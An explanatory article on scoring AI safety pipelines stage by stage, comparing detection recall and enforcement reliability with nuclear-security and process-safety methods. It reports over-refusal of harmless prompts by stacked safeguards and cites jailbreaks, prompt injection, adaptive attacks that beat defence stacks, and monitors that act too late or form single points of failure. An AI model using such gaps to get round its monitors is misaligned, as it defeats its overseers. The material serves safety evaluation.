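# Measuring AI safety pipelines stage by stage: detection recall, enforcement reliability and the risk that remains

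## What the stages of a safety pipeline are and how each is scored

A safety pipeline is the sequence of checks and actions meant to keep an AI system's harmful outputs or actions from taking effect. The large AI companies run one around the language models they sell, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and increasingly operate other software. A pipeline has to detect that a request, an answer or an action breaks the rules, and then stop it. Either step can fail, and the repairs differ. A filter that misses instructions for making a weapon needs better training, while one that detects them but only logs them needs to be connected to something that can block them.

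Each stage of the pipeline gets its own score. The scores are simple to calculate, but their denominators are easy to mix up, so it helps to look first at how the pipeline works.

### One harmful request

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's strongest models, describes the safeguards that apply when someone asks ChatGPT how to make a toxin more dangerous.

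The first stage is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse such requests. On the company's own test of severe biology prompts, the model responded safely 99.8% of the time.

If the model starts to answer anyway, a fast "topical classifier" (a program that sorts text into categories) checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, the "safety reasoner", assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if that category is high-risk. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. When these match a harmful pattern, the system pauses the output to the user, runs a separate check on the content, and then either resumes the output or stops it.

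The pipeline also has an account-level stage. Accounts that cross a risk threshold can go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, after which OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban them. A ban prevents further answers but does nothing about those the user has already read.

A safety pipeline has at least three kinds of step. Detection raises a flag, decision determines how to respond (by a rule, a model or a person), and enforcement carries out the block or ban. Computer security has long separated decision from enforcement, and *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) applies its terms to AI applications. A "policy enforcement point" intercepts a request and passes it to a "policy decision point", which looks up the relevant rules and returns a grant or a denial. The enforcement point must then carry out that decision.

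### One harmful action

An agent is a model that uses tools, so it can cause harm through its actions rather than its text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands and delete files on a user's computer. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. When the classifier blocks a call, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. At launch, Claude Code returned to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

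That classifier runs before the action, while OpenAI's misalignment monitor for agents runs alongside the action. The monitor reads the agent's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning), its actions and the conversation, and it can pause or end the conversation when it finds a potentially severe problem. For some requests made through OpenAI's API, it can only send an alert, because the system cannot link those requests into one history and halt it. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For example, if the monitor flags a database deletion a minute after an agent carries it out, detection has worked but enforcement has failed.

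### Stages in series and layers that back each other up

A stage is one step inside a safeguard. A layer is a complete safeguard that has its own detection and enforcement and could prevent the harm alone.

The stages inside a layer run in series, so if one stage fails, the whole layer fails. OpenAI's topical classifier and safety reasoner are arranged this way, although OpenAI calls them two "tiers", which sounds like a main system and a backup. If no topical classifier flags a message, the message never reaches the reasoner, however good the reasoner is.

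Layers combine in the opposite way, because harm gets through only if all of them fail. The model's refusal is one layer, since it both recognises the request and declines it. The filter with its block is another. Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, and the usual picture of it, from the accident researcher James Reason, is a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but a hazard passes through only where the holes line up, so extra layers help only to the extent that their holes are in different places.

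Baracaldo complains that practitioners mistake a single model for several layers of defence. Some write a rule into the model's instructions, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Further training makes the model less vulnerable, but no method to date removes the vulnerability entirely, and a hardened model is still one layer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also counts the model's trained refusals as one layer, alongside monitors, access controls and later action against accounts.

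### Scoring detection

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 95% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. It yields four figures:

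- Detection recall is the number of real violations that the detection stage flags, divided by all real violations: 95 / 100, or 95%.
- The false positive rate is the number of harmless cases that it flags, divided by all harmless cases: 9,999 / 999,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the number of flagged cases that are real violations, divided by all flagged cases: 95 / 10,094, or 0.94%.
- The base rate is the number of real violations, divided by all traffic: 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

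Fewer than one in a hundred of the filter's alerts is real, even though its recall and false positive rate both sound excellent. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so a 1% false positive rate produces about 100 false alerts for every harmful message. For half of its alerts to be real, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.0095%, roughly a hundred times lower.

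(Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter sorts correctly, is no help here. This filter scores 99.0%. A filter that never flags anything scores 99.99%.)

A base rate this low is realistic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and graded the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy, compared with 10 in the example. For disallowed sexual content, the forecast was 70 per 100,000. At that rate, the example filter would have a precision of about 6%, with the same recall and false positive rate. A filter's precision on one stream of traffic therefore does not transfer to another.

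The base rate also depends on where in the pipeline it is measured. OpenAI's forecasts cover answers the model produced, so they leave out the harmful requests it refused. A filter on incoming prompts faces a different base rate from a filter on outgoing answers, even in the same product.

False positives affect people doing legitimate work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* tells customers that they may run into "model refusals and classifier blocks" during security work that their access permits, so both the model and the classifiers produce false positives.

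Outsiders can rarely compute precision for account bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* page reports 1.1 million banned accounts for July to December 2024, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans. The overturned bans are about 4% of the appeals and 0.14% of all bans. Most banned users never appealed, and the page doesn't report whether their bans were correct, so the 0.14% can't be read as the share of bans that were mistaken.

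### Scoring enforcement

Banning every sender behind the 10,094 alerts would hit about 105 innocent users for each guilty one, so a pipeline might first send each alert to a second check, either a slower model or a human reviewer. If that check removes 99% of the false alerts, about 100 of them remain. If it also wrongly clears 5 of the 95 real ones, 90 remain, and precision rises from under 1% to about 47%. If the block then comes after the user has read the answer in 14 of those 90 cases, the pipeline stops 76 harmful messages.

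- Enforcement reliability is the number of correctly flagged violations for which the required action takes effect in time to prevent the harm, divided by all correctly flagged violations: 76 / 95, or 80%.
- The end-to-end prevention rate is the number of real violations that the whole pipeline prevents, divided by all real violations: 76 / 100, or 76%.
- The leak rate is what remains: 24 / 100, or 24%.

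Enforcement reliability is the probability that a harmful message is stopped in time given that it was flagged, or P(stopped in time | flagged). Its denominator is 95, not 100, because the five messages that the filter missed never reached the later stages. If the filter flagged only 10 of the 100 harmful messages and the block stopped all 10, enforcement reliability would be 100%, but 90 harmful messages would get through. The prevention rate of a single layer is the product of the two stage rates, here 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If another layer caught some of the 24 leaked messages, the prevention rate of the whole pipeline would be higher than 76%.

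Whoever scores the pipeline also has to decide where detection ends. The example counts the second check as part of enforcement. Counting it as part of detection instead would lower recall to 90% and raise enforcement reliability to 76 / 90, or 84%. The prevention rate would still be 76%. Two companies with identical pipelines could therefore correctly publish different recall and enforcement figures.

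For the monitor around GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% on a biology test set and 80.6% on a cybersecurity test set. These figures measure detection by the topical classifier and the safety reasoner together. OpenAI calls this the "end-to-end performance of the hierarchical system", but the figures are not end-to-end prevention rates in the sense used here, because they don't cover anything after detection.

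### A published pair of scores

Few sources report detection and prevention over the same denominator. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does, though it comes from outside AI safety. It tested AI assistants that observe a person doing an everyday task and give advice in text. In the cooking version, a second model plays the cook, and the test software makes the cook start on planned mistakes, such as plating the ingredients in the wrong order. The assistant cannot touch anything in the kitchen, so it has to identify the mistake and persuade the cook to stop.

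Detection recall in this test is the share of triggered errors that the assistant correctly identifies within a set window. Error prevention is the share of triggered errors that the cook abandons before the point of no return, so it is an end-to-end prevention rate in the terms used above. Both measures exclude planned mistakes that the cook never started. Dividing error prevention by recall gives a rough enforcement reliability, added here as the last column.

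| Assistant and response delay | Detection recall | Error prevention | Prevention ÷ recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fixed 2.4 seconds | 86.0% | 67.0% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, measured delay | 64.2% | 43.6% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, measured delay | 67.5% | 35.7% | 53% |
| Muse Glimmer, measured delay | 60.7% | 45.5% | 75% |

In a simulated cooking test with a short fixed delay, Claude Opus 5.5 identified 86% of the cook's mistakes and prevented 67%. Both figures fell when the simulation used its real response time, which averaged 6.4 seconds. With real delays, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest recall of any assistant, but Meta's Muse Glimmer prevented the most mistakes. Muse Glimmer responded in 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.2 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol. Speed probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the cook also has to accept the advice.

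These are kitchen slips, so the percentages don't show how well any safety pipeline works. The last column is also only approximate. In an appendix on a separate training experiment, Zheng and colleagues describe a scoring rule that gives credit for correctly naming an error up to 30 simulation steps (36 seconds) after the cook has committed it. Under a rule like that, a correct warning raises recall even if it comes too late to prevent the error, and the delay counts as poor enforcement even when the detector caused it.

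## The case for measuring each stage separately

Three layers that each prevent about 59% of violations can need three different repairs. For every 1,000 violations, they might perform like this:

| Layer | Detection recall | Enforcement reliability | Missed | Flagged but not stopped in time | Prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 99% | 60% | 10 | 396 | 594 |
| B | 60% | 99% | 400 | 6 | 594 |
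| C | 77% | 77% | 230 | 177 | 593 |

Layer A needs faster or more reliable blocking, layer B needs a better detector, and layer C needs both. Someone who tests only the finished product would measure 59% for all three layers and have to guess which repair each one needs.

The stage scores also help predict which layer will become much less effective when conditions change. Layers A and B start with the same overall score. If users find a new way to disguise harmful requests that doubles the share each detector misses, layer A misses 2% and still prevents 59% of violations, while layer B misses 80% and prevents only 20%. If instead a surge in traffic slows human review and doubles the share of flagged violations that get through, layer A prevents only 20% and layer B still prevents 59%.

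### The arithmetic

A layer's prevention rate is the product of its detection recall, R, and its enforcement reliability, E:

P(prevented) = P(flagged) × P(stopped in time | flagged) = R × E

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. It doesn't require the two stages to be independent, but E has to describe the same violations that the detector flagged.

The leak rate splits into two parts:

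1 − RE = (1 − R) + R(1 − E)

The first term is the share of violations the detector misses, and the second is the share it flags but the layer fails to stop. For layer A, these are 1% and 39.6%.

Repairing one stage can't prevent more violations than that stage currently lets through, and repairing detection gains less when enforcement is weak. With perfect recall, layer A would prevent 60% of violations, an improvement of less than one percentage point, because a layer can't prevent a larger share of violations than its weaker stage handles. Raising its enforcement reliability from 0.60 to 0.90 without changing the detector would prevent 0.99 × 0.90, or 89%. In general, an extra point of recall adds E points of prevention and an extra point of enforcement adds R points, so if both take the same effort, improving the weaker stage prevents more violations.

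If several layers fail independently, which real layers may not, their combined leak rate is the product of their separate leak rates:

Leak rate = (1 − R₁E₁) × (1 − R₂E₂) × … × (1 − RₙEₙ)

Under that assumption, adding a second copy of layer A would cut the leak rate from 40.6% to 16.5%. Raising enforcement in the original layer to 0.90 would cut it to 10.9%. The overall score of 59% doesn't show that improving enforcement would help more here than adding a second layer.

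Separate measurement can also need far fewer tests. If a safeguard stops every one of n test attacks, its true leak rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred attacks on each of two layers, all stopped, would put each layer's leak rate below 3% and the product below 0.09%. Showing the same thing by testing the two layers together would take about 3,300 attacks without a failure. (This relies heavily on independence, and the confidence in the product is a little lower, since both bounds have to hold.)

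### What extra layers do to harmless traffic

False positives accumulate in the same way. If any layer may block a message, a harmless message gets through only when every layer lets it pass. Where Bᵢ is the share of harmless messages that layer i wrongly blocks, and the layers again err independently:

Share of harmless messages blocked = 1 − (1 − B₁) × (1 − B₂) × … × (1 − Bₙ)

If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages, together they block 2.97%. In a service with 999,900 harmless messages, that is about 29,700 wrongly blocked messages, compared with about 10,000 for a single layer. Ten such layers would block 9.6%.

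Designers can get the opposite effect by making two detectors agree before anything happens. For two independent classifiers, each with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the choice looks like this:

| Rule | Detection recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use one classifier | 90% | 1% |
| Block if either flags | 99% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag | 81% | 0.01% |

OpenAI's topical classifier and safety reasoner follow the last rule, which spares a lot of harmless traffic but lowers recall somewhat. A single prevention rate would show the lower recall but not how much harmless traffic was spared.

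### Alarms and guards

The method is much older than AI safety. Engineers who protect nuclear sites multiply the probability of interrupting an intruder by the probability of then defeating him. *Neutralization and System Effectiveness* (Paulus, 1988) describes software for estimating the second probability, the first version of which dates from 1980.

Snell (2014), of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, gives the formula as:

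P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

P(E), the system's effectiveness, is the probability that it defeats the adversary. P(I), for interruption, is the probability that guards arrive in time to stop the attack. P(N), for neutralisation, is the probability that guards who arrive in time kill, capture or drive off the intruders.

In one of Snell's examples, an intruder climbs a fence, crosses a yard, blows open a door, crosses the building, cuts through an inner surface and sabotages a pump. Guards need 120 seconds to respond, so an alarm helps only if the intruder still has more than 120 seconds of work to do.

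| Step | Probability of detection | Seconds left for the intruder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fence | 0.1 | 257 |
| Yard | 0.1 | 250 |
| Door | 0.6 | 205 |
| Building interior | 0.1 | 165 |
| Inner surface | 0.7 | 105 |
| Vital area | 0 | 50 |
| Pump | 1 | 50 |

Only the first four steps count towards interruption, so the probability of interruption is P(I) = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.71. Ten guards beat seven intruders with probability 0.9, so the system's effectiveness is 0.71 × 0.9 = 0.64. In another case, interruption is certain, but only four guards face the seven intruders and their probability of winning is 0.06. The system's effectiveness is therefore also 0.06, and better alarms cannot raise it.

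P(I) and P(N) don't match R and E exactly, because P(I) covers both detection and arriving in time. On the path to the pump, detection is certain by the last step, so recall is 100% and enforcement reliability is 64%. R × E still equals P(I) × P(N), but a site that reported only its recall would hide the 36% of cases in which enforcement fails.

Snell also gives a finer version with four factors: a sensor has to react, someone has to assess the alarm correctly, the guards have to arrive in time, and they have to win. The first two together make up the probability of detection. The analyst calculates the chance that each sensor is the first to lead to a detection, multiplies it by the chances of interruption and neutralisation from that point, and adds up the results. One example has five sensors:

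| Sensor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Interruption | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Neutralisation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At least one sensor leads to a detection 94% of the time, but the system defeats the intruder only 56% of the time. If faster guards raised the chance of interruption after the third sensor from 50% to 95%, the system's success rate would rise to 73%. Making that sensor perfect would raise the success rate to only 62%, even though the sensor now misses a quarter of the intruders who reach it.

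Regulators often set a minimum for the product of the two factors, such as 85% (Osborn, 2020, *Physical Security Modeling*). Each factor then has to exceed 85%, and if they are equal, each has to reach about 92%. Because intruders choose their route, Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) gives the whole site the score of its weakest path. The equivalent for an AI pipeline would be to score each type of attack separately and take the worst result.

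Sandia's analysts already doubted one use of the multiplication in 2007, although Snell and Osborn still presented the formula years later. A Sandia course that year calculated interruption in one simple model and neutralisation in another, then multiplied the results. Its training material described this practice as "now-discredited", but the course used it because full simulations were impractical in a classroom. Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, recommend simulating the whole attack instead, as a pilot study did for the Monticello nuclear plant in the United States.

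This is a valid objection to multiplying figures from separate models, but a weaker objection to measuring each stage. In the simulations that Pickrell and colleagues recommend, the software makes a random draw at each sensor and compares it with that sensor's probability of detection, so somebody still has to measure those probabilities. Pickrell and colleagues also keep the multiplication for sites with few whole-system results. A site with fewer than 33 data points multiplies its combined probability of detection by a slightly adjusted share of the exercises its guards won.

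### Sensors and valves

Chemical plants and oil facilities use automatic systems that shut equipment down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. The main international standards for these systems are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which adapts it for the process industry. Such a system has a sensor that detects the problem, a logic solver that decides what to do, and a final element, usually a valve, that does it. These three parts correspond closely to detection, decision and enforcement in an AI safety pipeline.

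Engineers give each part a probability of failure on demand, or PFD, which is the chance that it won't work when the plant needs it. They then add these up:

PFD(total) ≈ PFD(sensor) + PFD(logic) + PFD(final element)

Adding the failure rates of the two stages approximates the exact leak rate, which is one minus the product of their success rates. The approximation is close when the failure rates are tiny, but it overstates the leak when safeguards are weak. With a recall of 0.80 and an enforcement reliability of 0.60, adding the failure rates gives a leak of 60%, but the true figure is 52%.

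The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of workshop slides from an industry group, works through a pressure protection system:

| Part | PFD | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three pressure sensors, of which two must agree | 0.000236 | 18% |
| Logic solver | 0.0000019 | 0.1% |
| Two valves, either of which is enough | 0.00105 | 82% |
| Whole system | 0.00129 | |

The system fails about once in 777 demands, and the valves cause most of the failures. To reach the next safety integrity level (SIL, the standards' four-step scale), it would have to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The valves alone fail more often than that, so even perfect sensors and a perfect logic solver would not be enough.

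The breakdown also shows where an optimistic assumption most understates the risk. In a later version of the calculation, the association no longer assumes that yearly tests find every hidden fault. Its example valve test finds only 85% of faults because it doesn't check for internal leaks. The valves' PFD rises from 0.00105 to 0.00271, and the whole system now fails about once in 295 demands.

Plant operators are supposed to keep these figures up to date. According to Lundteigen's textbook chapter *Functional Safety* (2026), they record and classify failures, regularly recalculate the PFD from the failure rates they have observed, and replace equipment or test it more often if the PFD is too high. The standard's formulas are guidance, and engineers may use other suitable methods.

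AI companies can adopt this routine more safely than they can assume their own numbers will be as precise. The calculation covers random hardware failures, such as a sticking valve. Lundteigen treats systematic faults separately because engineers can't always include them in a reliability calculation. The standards try to limit these faults through rules for designing and checking the system. A classifier's failure to catch a particular disguise resembles a systematic fault, because the classifier may miss that disguise every time, and users can pass the trick on.

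### An early AI example: ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is unusual in giving separate figures for the stages of one pipeline. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, in July 2025. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of risk as a precaution. The later pipeline for GPT-5.6 had the same basic design, but OpenAI reported only a combined recall figure for its two monitoring tiers.

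| Part of the pipeline | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model training | Difficult prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 0.879 safe responses |
| Model training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 safe responses |
| Topical classifier | Text representative of real traffic, with automatic labels for biology | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, and borderline cases, with labels from biology experts | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |
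| Account enforcement | Two days of traffic from the testers | Staff banned the active testers' accounts |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The reasoning monitor is the slower model that OpenAI calls the safety reasoner in its later documents.

The topical classifier and the reasoning monitor run in series, so their combined recall is 0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.804. If the system blocks everything the monitor flags, the monitoring layer leaks about 19.6% of harmful answers. The model's training leaks 12.1% on the difficult prompts, so if the two layers fail independently, the overall leak rate is 0.121 × 0.196, or about 2.4%. On the other set of prompts, the model's score of 0.969 means its training leaks 3.1%, which lowers the overall rate to about 0.6%.

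The stage figures also help in deciding what to work on. A perfect topical classifier would reduce the 2.4% only to 2.0%, while a perfect reasoning monitor would reduce it to 0.5%.

None of these percentages estimates how often ChatGPT agent leaked harmful biology, because each factor comes from a different test set. The 0.960 is the share of biology-related text that the classifier recognised as biology, and most of that text was presumably harmless. The 0.838 comes from examples that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The formula needs the monitors' recall on the harmful answers that the model gave after its training had failed. That recall could be higher than 0.80, because the examples behind the 0.838 were hard, or lower, because a prompt that gets past the model's training may also get past the monitors.

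Enforcement is the least certain part of the calculation. OpenAI lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both the classifier and the monitor but doesn't define the term beside the figures. It may mean the share of the time that each component runs properly, in which case including it barely changes the result. The figures don't establish that a block arrives before the user has read the answer. OpenAI acknowledges that forbidden content could briefly appear in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in the display of its steps, even if the system then blocks the final answer. If blocks came in time for only 90% of flagged answers, the illustrative leak rate would rise from 2.4% to 3.3%, and at 60% it would be 6.3%.

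The test of account enforcement doesn't fill this gap. OpenAI sent two days of traffic from its testers through the enforcement pipeline, which put every active tester into a queue for human review. Staff then reviewed and banned the accounts. This is good evidence that the parts were connected, but OpenAI doesn't report how many accounts were banned or how long after the violations. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need weeks or months of persistent attempts to cause severe harm, so a ban after several days could still come early enough, provided that the attacker doesn't open another account.

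The same document reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, attacked ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which let an attack past some of the defences but not all. A pass-or-fail test of the whole pipeline, recording only whether harmful content reached the user, would have counted all three as successful defences. By looking at the layers separately, FAR.AI could also warn that monitoring of the agent's reasoning and tool use was a potential single point of failure, because the system relied on it heavily.

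## The case for testing the assembled system

Users and attackers interact with a finished product, in which a model, several filters and a blocking mechanism all act on the same request. The figure that matters to anyone a leak could harm is how often harmful content gets through all of these components. Testing the assembled system measures that leak rate directly, without assuming that the components fail independently or having to decide where detection ends and enforcement begins. On this view, stage scores help engineers with repairs but are weak evidence that the product is safe.

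Some developers of single components acknowledge that their tests don't cover the whole system. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a screen for genome-editing plans written by AI agents. The developers showed that rewording the free text around a plan doesn't change the screen's verdict, but they note that this does not establish end-to-end security. They did not test the whole chain from a user's request to an order for DNA, which also depends on the program that turns the request into a plan and on what happens after approval.

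### Figures from different tests

Leak rates can be multiplied only if they describe the same cases, but OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT agent came from several test sets. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how wrong an estimate built from separate tests can be. They put six safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. First they tested each safeguard separately on 100 harmful requests, using an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard. The attack succeeded 65% to 75% of the time, compared with 74% against the model without safeguards.

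Multiplying those six rates would give a leak rate of about 14%, which is too low mostly because it counts the model's own resistance six times. A more careful estimate is the share of requests on which all six safeguards failed, which was 47.3%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, it failed on 57.3% of requests.

Chance probably explains part of the gap. The attack searches at random, so a request that gets past a safeguard in one run may fail in the next, and requiring six separate successes underestimates how often one attack on the whole stack can succeed. The estimate was also too low for Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily. It was 1.3%, while the assembled stack failed on 6.3%.

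Separate tests also underestimated how many harmless prompts the full system would refuse. With a seventh safeguard added, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. One adds a cautious instruction, and the other runs altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote.

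### What reaches a later stage

Using one test set for every stage doesn't solve the problem if each stage gets the full set. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive, 900 plain and 100 disguised. The model refuses nearly all the plain ones but only 40 of the disguised ones. A filter behind it flags 95% of plain requests and 30% of disguised ones.

| | Plain | Disguised | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
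| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Filter flags, if tested on all of them | 855 | 30 | 885 (88.5%) |
| Model lets through | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Filter flags, of those 80 | 19 | 18 | 37 (46%) |
| Leaks | 1 | 42 | 43 |

The filter's recall is 88.5% on all requests but 46% on those that reach it in use. Multiplying the model's leak rate of 8% by the filter's overall miss rate of 11.5% predicts about 9 leaks, but there are 43, because the model has already removed the easy cases and the filter faces mostly hard ones. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar result. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, but the second caught only about half of those the first missed.

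An earlier safeguard can also alter what a later one receives. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied defences against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. One defence, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the agent treats it as untrusted. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. Spotlighting's markers made the title long enough to trigger a second defence, CommandSans, which deleted "Help" because it looked like a command. When CommandSans ran first, the title was too short to trigger it, and the agent copied the title correctly.

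*The Price of Safety* (2026) reports a simpler failure. The researchers wrapped four defences for an agent's memory around one another, and one could no longer reach the stored data, so it failed on every question. They noticed the resulting crash and fixed the fault, but warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

### Retries, fallbacks and timing

A pipeline that lets through 2% of attempts looks strong when each attack is tested once. If a user can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Attackers can do better by learning from each blocked attempt. Chen and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to five attempts per task, with feedback on the earlier ones. It beat each of the three defence stacks they tested in one task out of eight or ten. Ready-made attacks had succeeded against the same stacks in at most 0.4%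 of runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards sometimes get in the way of legitimate work, so OpenAI lets users retry prompts on less capable models. These fallback models can probably do less damage, but a test that stops at the first block doesn't measure how they respond.

The same safeguards may also work differently with another model. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a test of attacks on AI agents acting as control-room operators, one set of guardrails cut attack success by up to 16.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini but raised it by 9.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. This may be because the guardrails react only to structured messages, such as action requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 put more of its harmful output into ordinary prose. The comparison covered only two of the benchmark's four scenarios.

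A guard can detect every unsafe action and still prevent no harm if it detects them too late. In *S^3*, Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026) tested a guard that watches an agent doing simulated household tasks. In one set of tests, the agent planned safely but made a mistake in carrying out the plan, such as spilling water on an electrical appliance. With its recovery function off, the guard detected every such case, but the harm still occurred every time because the action had already happened. With recovery on, the guard could switch off the appliance and remove the water, and the measured harm rate fell to zero.

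### Seeded tests and shared inputs

A seeded test places a known violation in live or realistic traffic and follows it to the end. For a system like BioFirewall, testers could enter a harmless stand-in for a dangerous request at the start of the chain and see whether an order reaches the DNA supplier. This can expose mundane failures, such as an alert that nobody reads or a filter that someone forgot to connect. Testers also know how many violations they planted, so they can count the ones the system missed, which they can't do with ordinary traffic. The result applies only to violations like the planted ones, so crude examples will make the pipeline look more effective than it is.

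A shared-input test runs every safeguard on the same cases, including those that an earlier safeguard would have stopped. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with 800 attack prompts. Their guard model, a separate network trained to recognise harmful text, blocked 786. Four of the other six safeguards were nearly useless against this attack, blocking 0, 0, 7 and 30 prompts and otherwise returning the model's usual answer. Comparing them with the bare model was essential, because two safeguards that never act always fail on the same prompts and could seem to share a hidden weakness.

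Testing safeguards on the same inputs shows which of them miss the same cases, but it doesn't measure the effects of running them in sequence. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat a reordering of the same seven safeguards as a different system that needs its own estimate.

### Switching safeguards on and off

To find what each safeguard adds, testers can run the assembled system with different combinations switched on. Three safeguards give 2³, or eight, combinations. Chen and colleagues tested 66 versions built from 13 defences, each on 40 harmless tasks and 240 attacks, and their results include all eight combinations of these three:

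| Defences switched on | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Delimiters | 11.2% | 92.5% |
| ToolFilter | 4.2% | 52.5% |
| CommandSans | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| Delimiters, CommandSans | 2.1% | 82.5% |
| ToolFilter, CommandSans | 3.3% | 52.5% |
| All three | 3.3% | 50.0% |

Delimiters puts marks around outside text, and ToolFilter limits which tools the agent can use. Together they brought attack success down to 0.4%, below the 3.5% expected if each defence had cut it by the same proportion as it did alone.

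The effect of CommandSans depends on which other defenses are in place. It lowers attack success by 9.1 points when added to Delimiters, but raises it by 2.9 points when added to Delimiters and ToolFilter. In the second case, successful attacks rose from 1 to 8 out of 240, so chance could account for some of the increase. Another plausible cause is that CommandSans can delete the marks that Delimiters adds. When Chen and colleagues preserved the marks, attack success with all three defenses fell to zero.

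A whole-system test also has to include harmless tasks, because a broken system can look safe. One stack of four defences stopped all 240 attacks but completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between defences and only 6 to a single defence. Attacks tailored to the stack succeeded 8% of the time, the same rate as for the far more useful pair of Delimiters and ToolFilter.

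### The typed action contracts experiment

In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) switched off several safeguards at once in working business software. Their assistant turns a request such as "update John's phone number" into an action on customer records. Each action has a "typed contract", which specifies the inputs it needs, who may use it, how to check it and which code carries it out.

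The experiment used 25 scenarios in seven families, including forbidden actions, missing information, ambiguous names and requests that reached into another team's workspace. Sohail and Haider ran each scenario once with every safeguard on and once with three off: the filter that hides forbidden actions from the model, the check on inputs, and the step that asks a person to confirm. The business software's own checks on permissions and workspaces stayed on in both runs.

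| | All safeguards on | Three switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 2 |
| Permission filter stopped | 3 | off |
| Input check stopped | 2 | off |
| Confirmation step held | 6 | off |
| Workspace check stopped | 2 | 3 |
| Software's own permission check stopped | 0 | 3 |
| Software's other checks stopped | 0 | 2 |

In the two unsafe actions, the assistant changed or added to the wrong client's records. The user had permission and the input was valid, so the software accepted both actions. With the safeguards on, the assistant could list the matching clients and ask which one the user meant.

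The permission filter shows how counting the actions a safeguard stops can overstate the harm it prevents. The filter stopped three forbidden actions, but with it off, the software's own permission check also stopped three. In these scenarios, the filter prevented no additional harm, though it did give the user a clearer response.

The safeguards also helped with ordinary work. When a request lacked an email address, the input check named the missing field and the assistant asked for it. Without the check, the assistant received only a general error and guessed.

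The safety result is weak evidence, because if two unsafe actions fell at random among the 50 trials, both would land in the same condition about half the time. Sohail and Haider also switched off three safeguards together, so we can't tell from the totals how much each one contributed. They left switching them off one at a time to future work.

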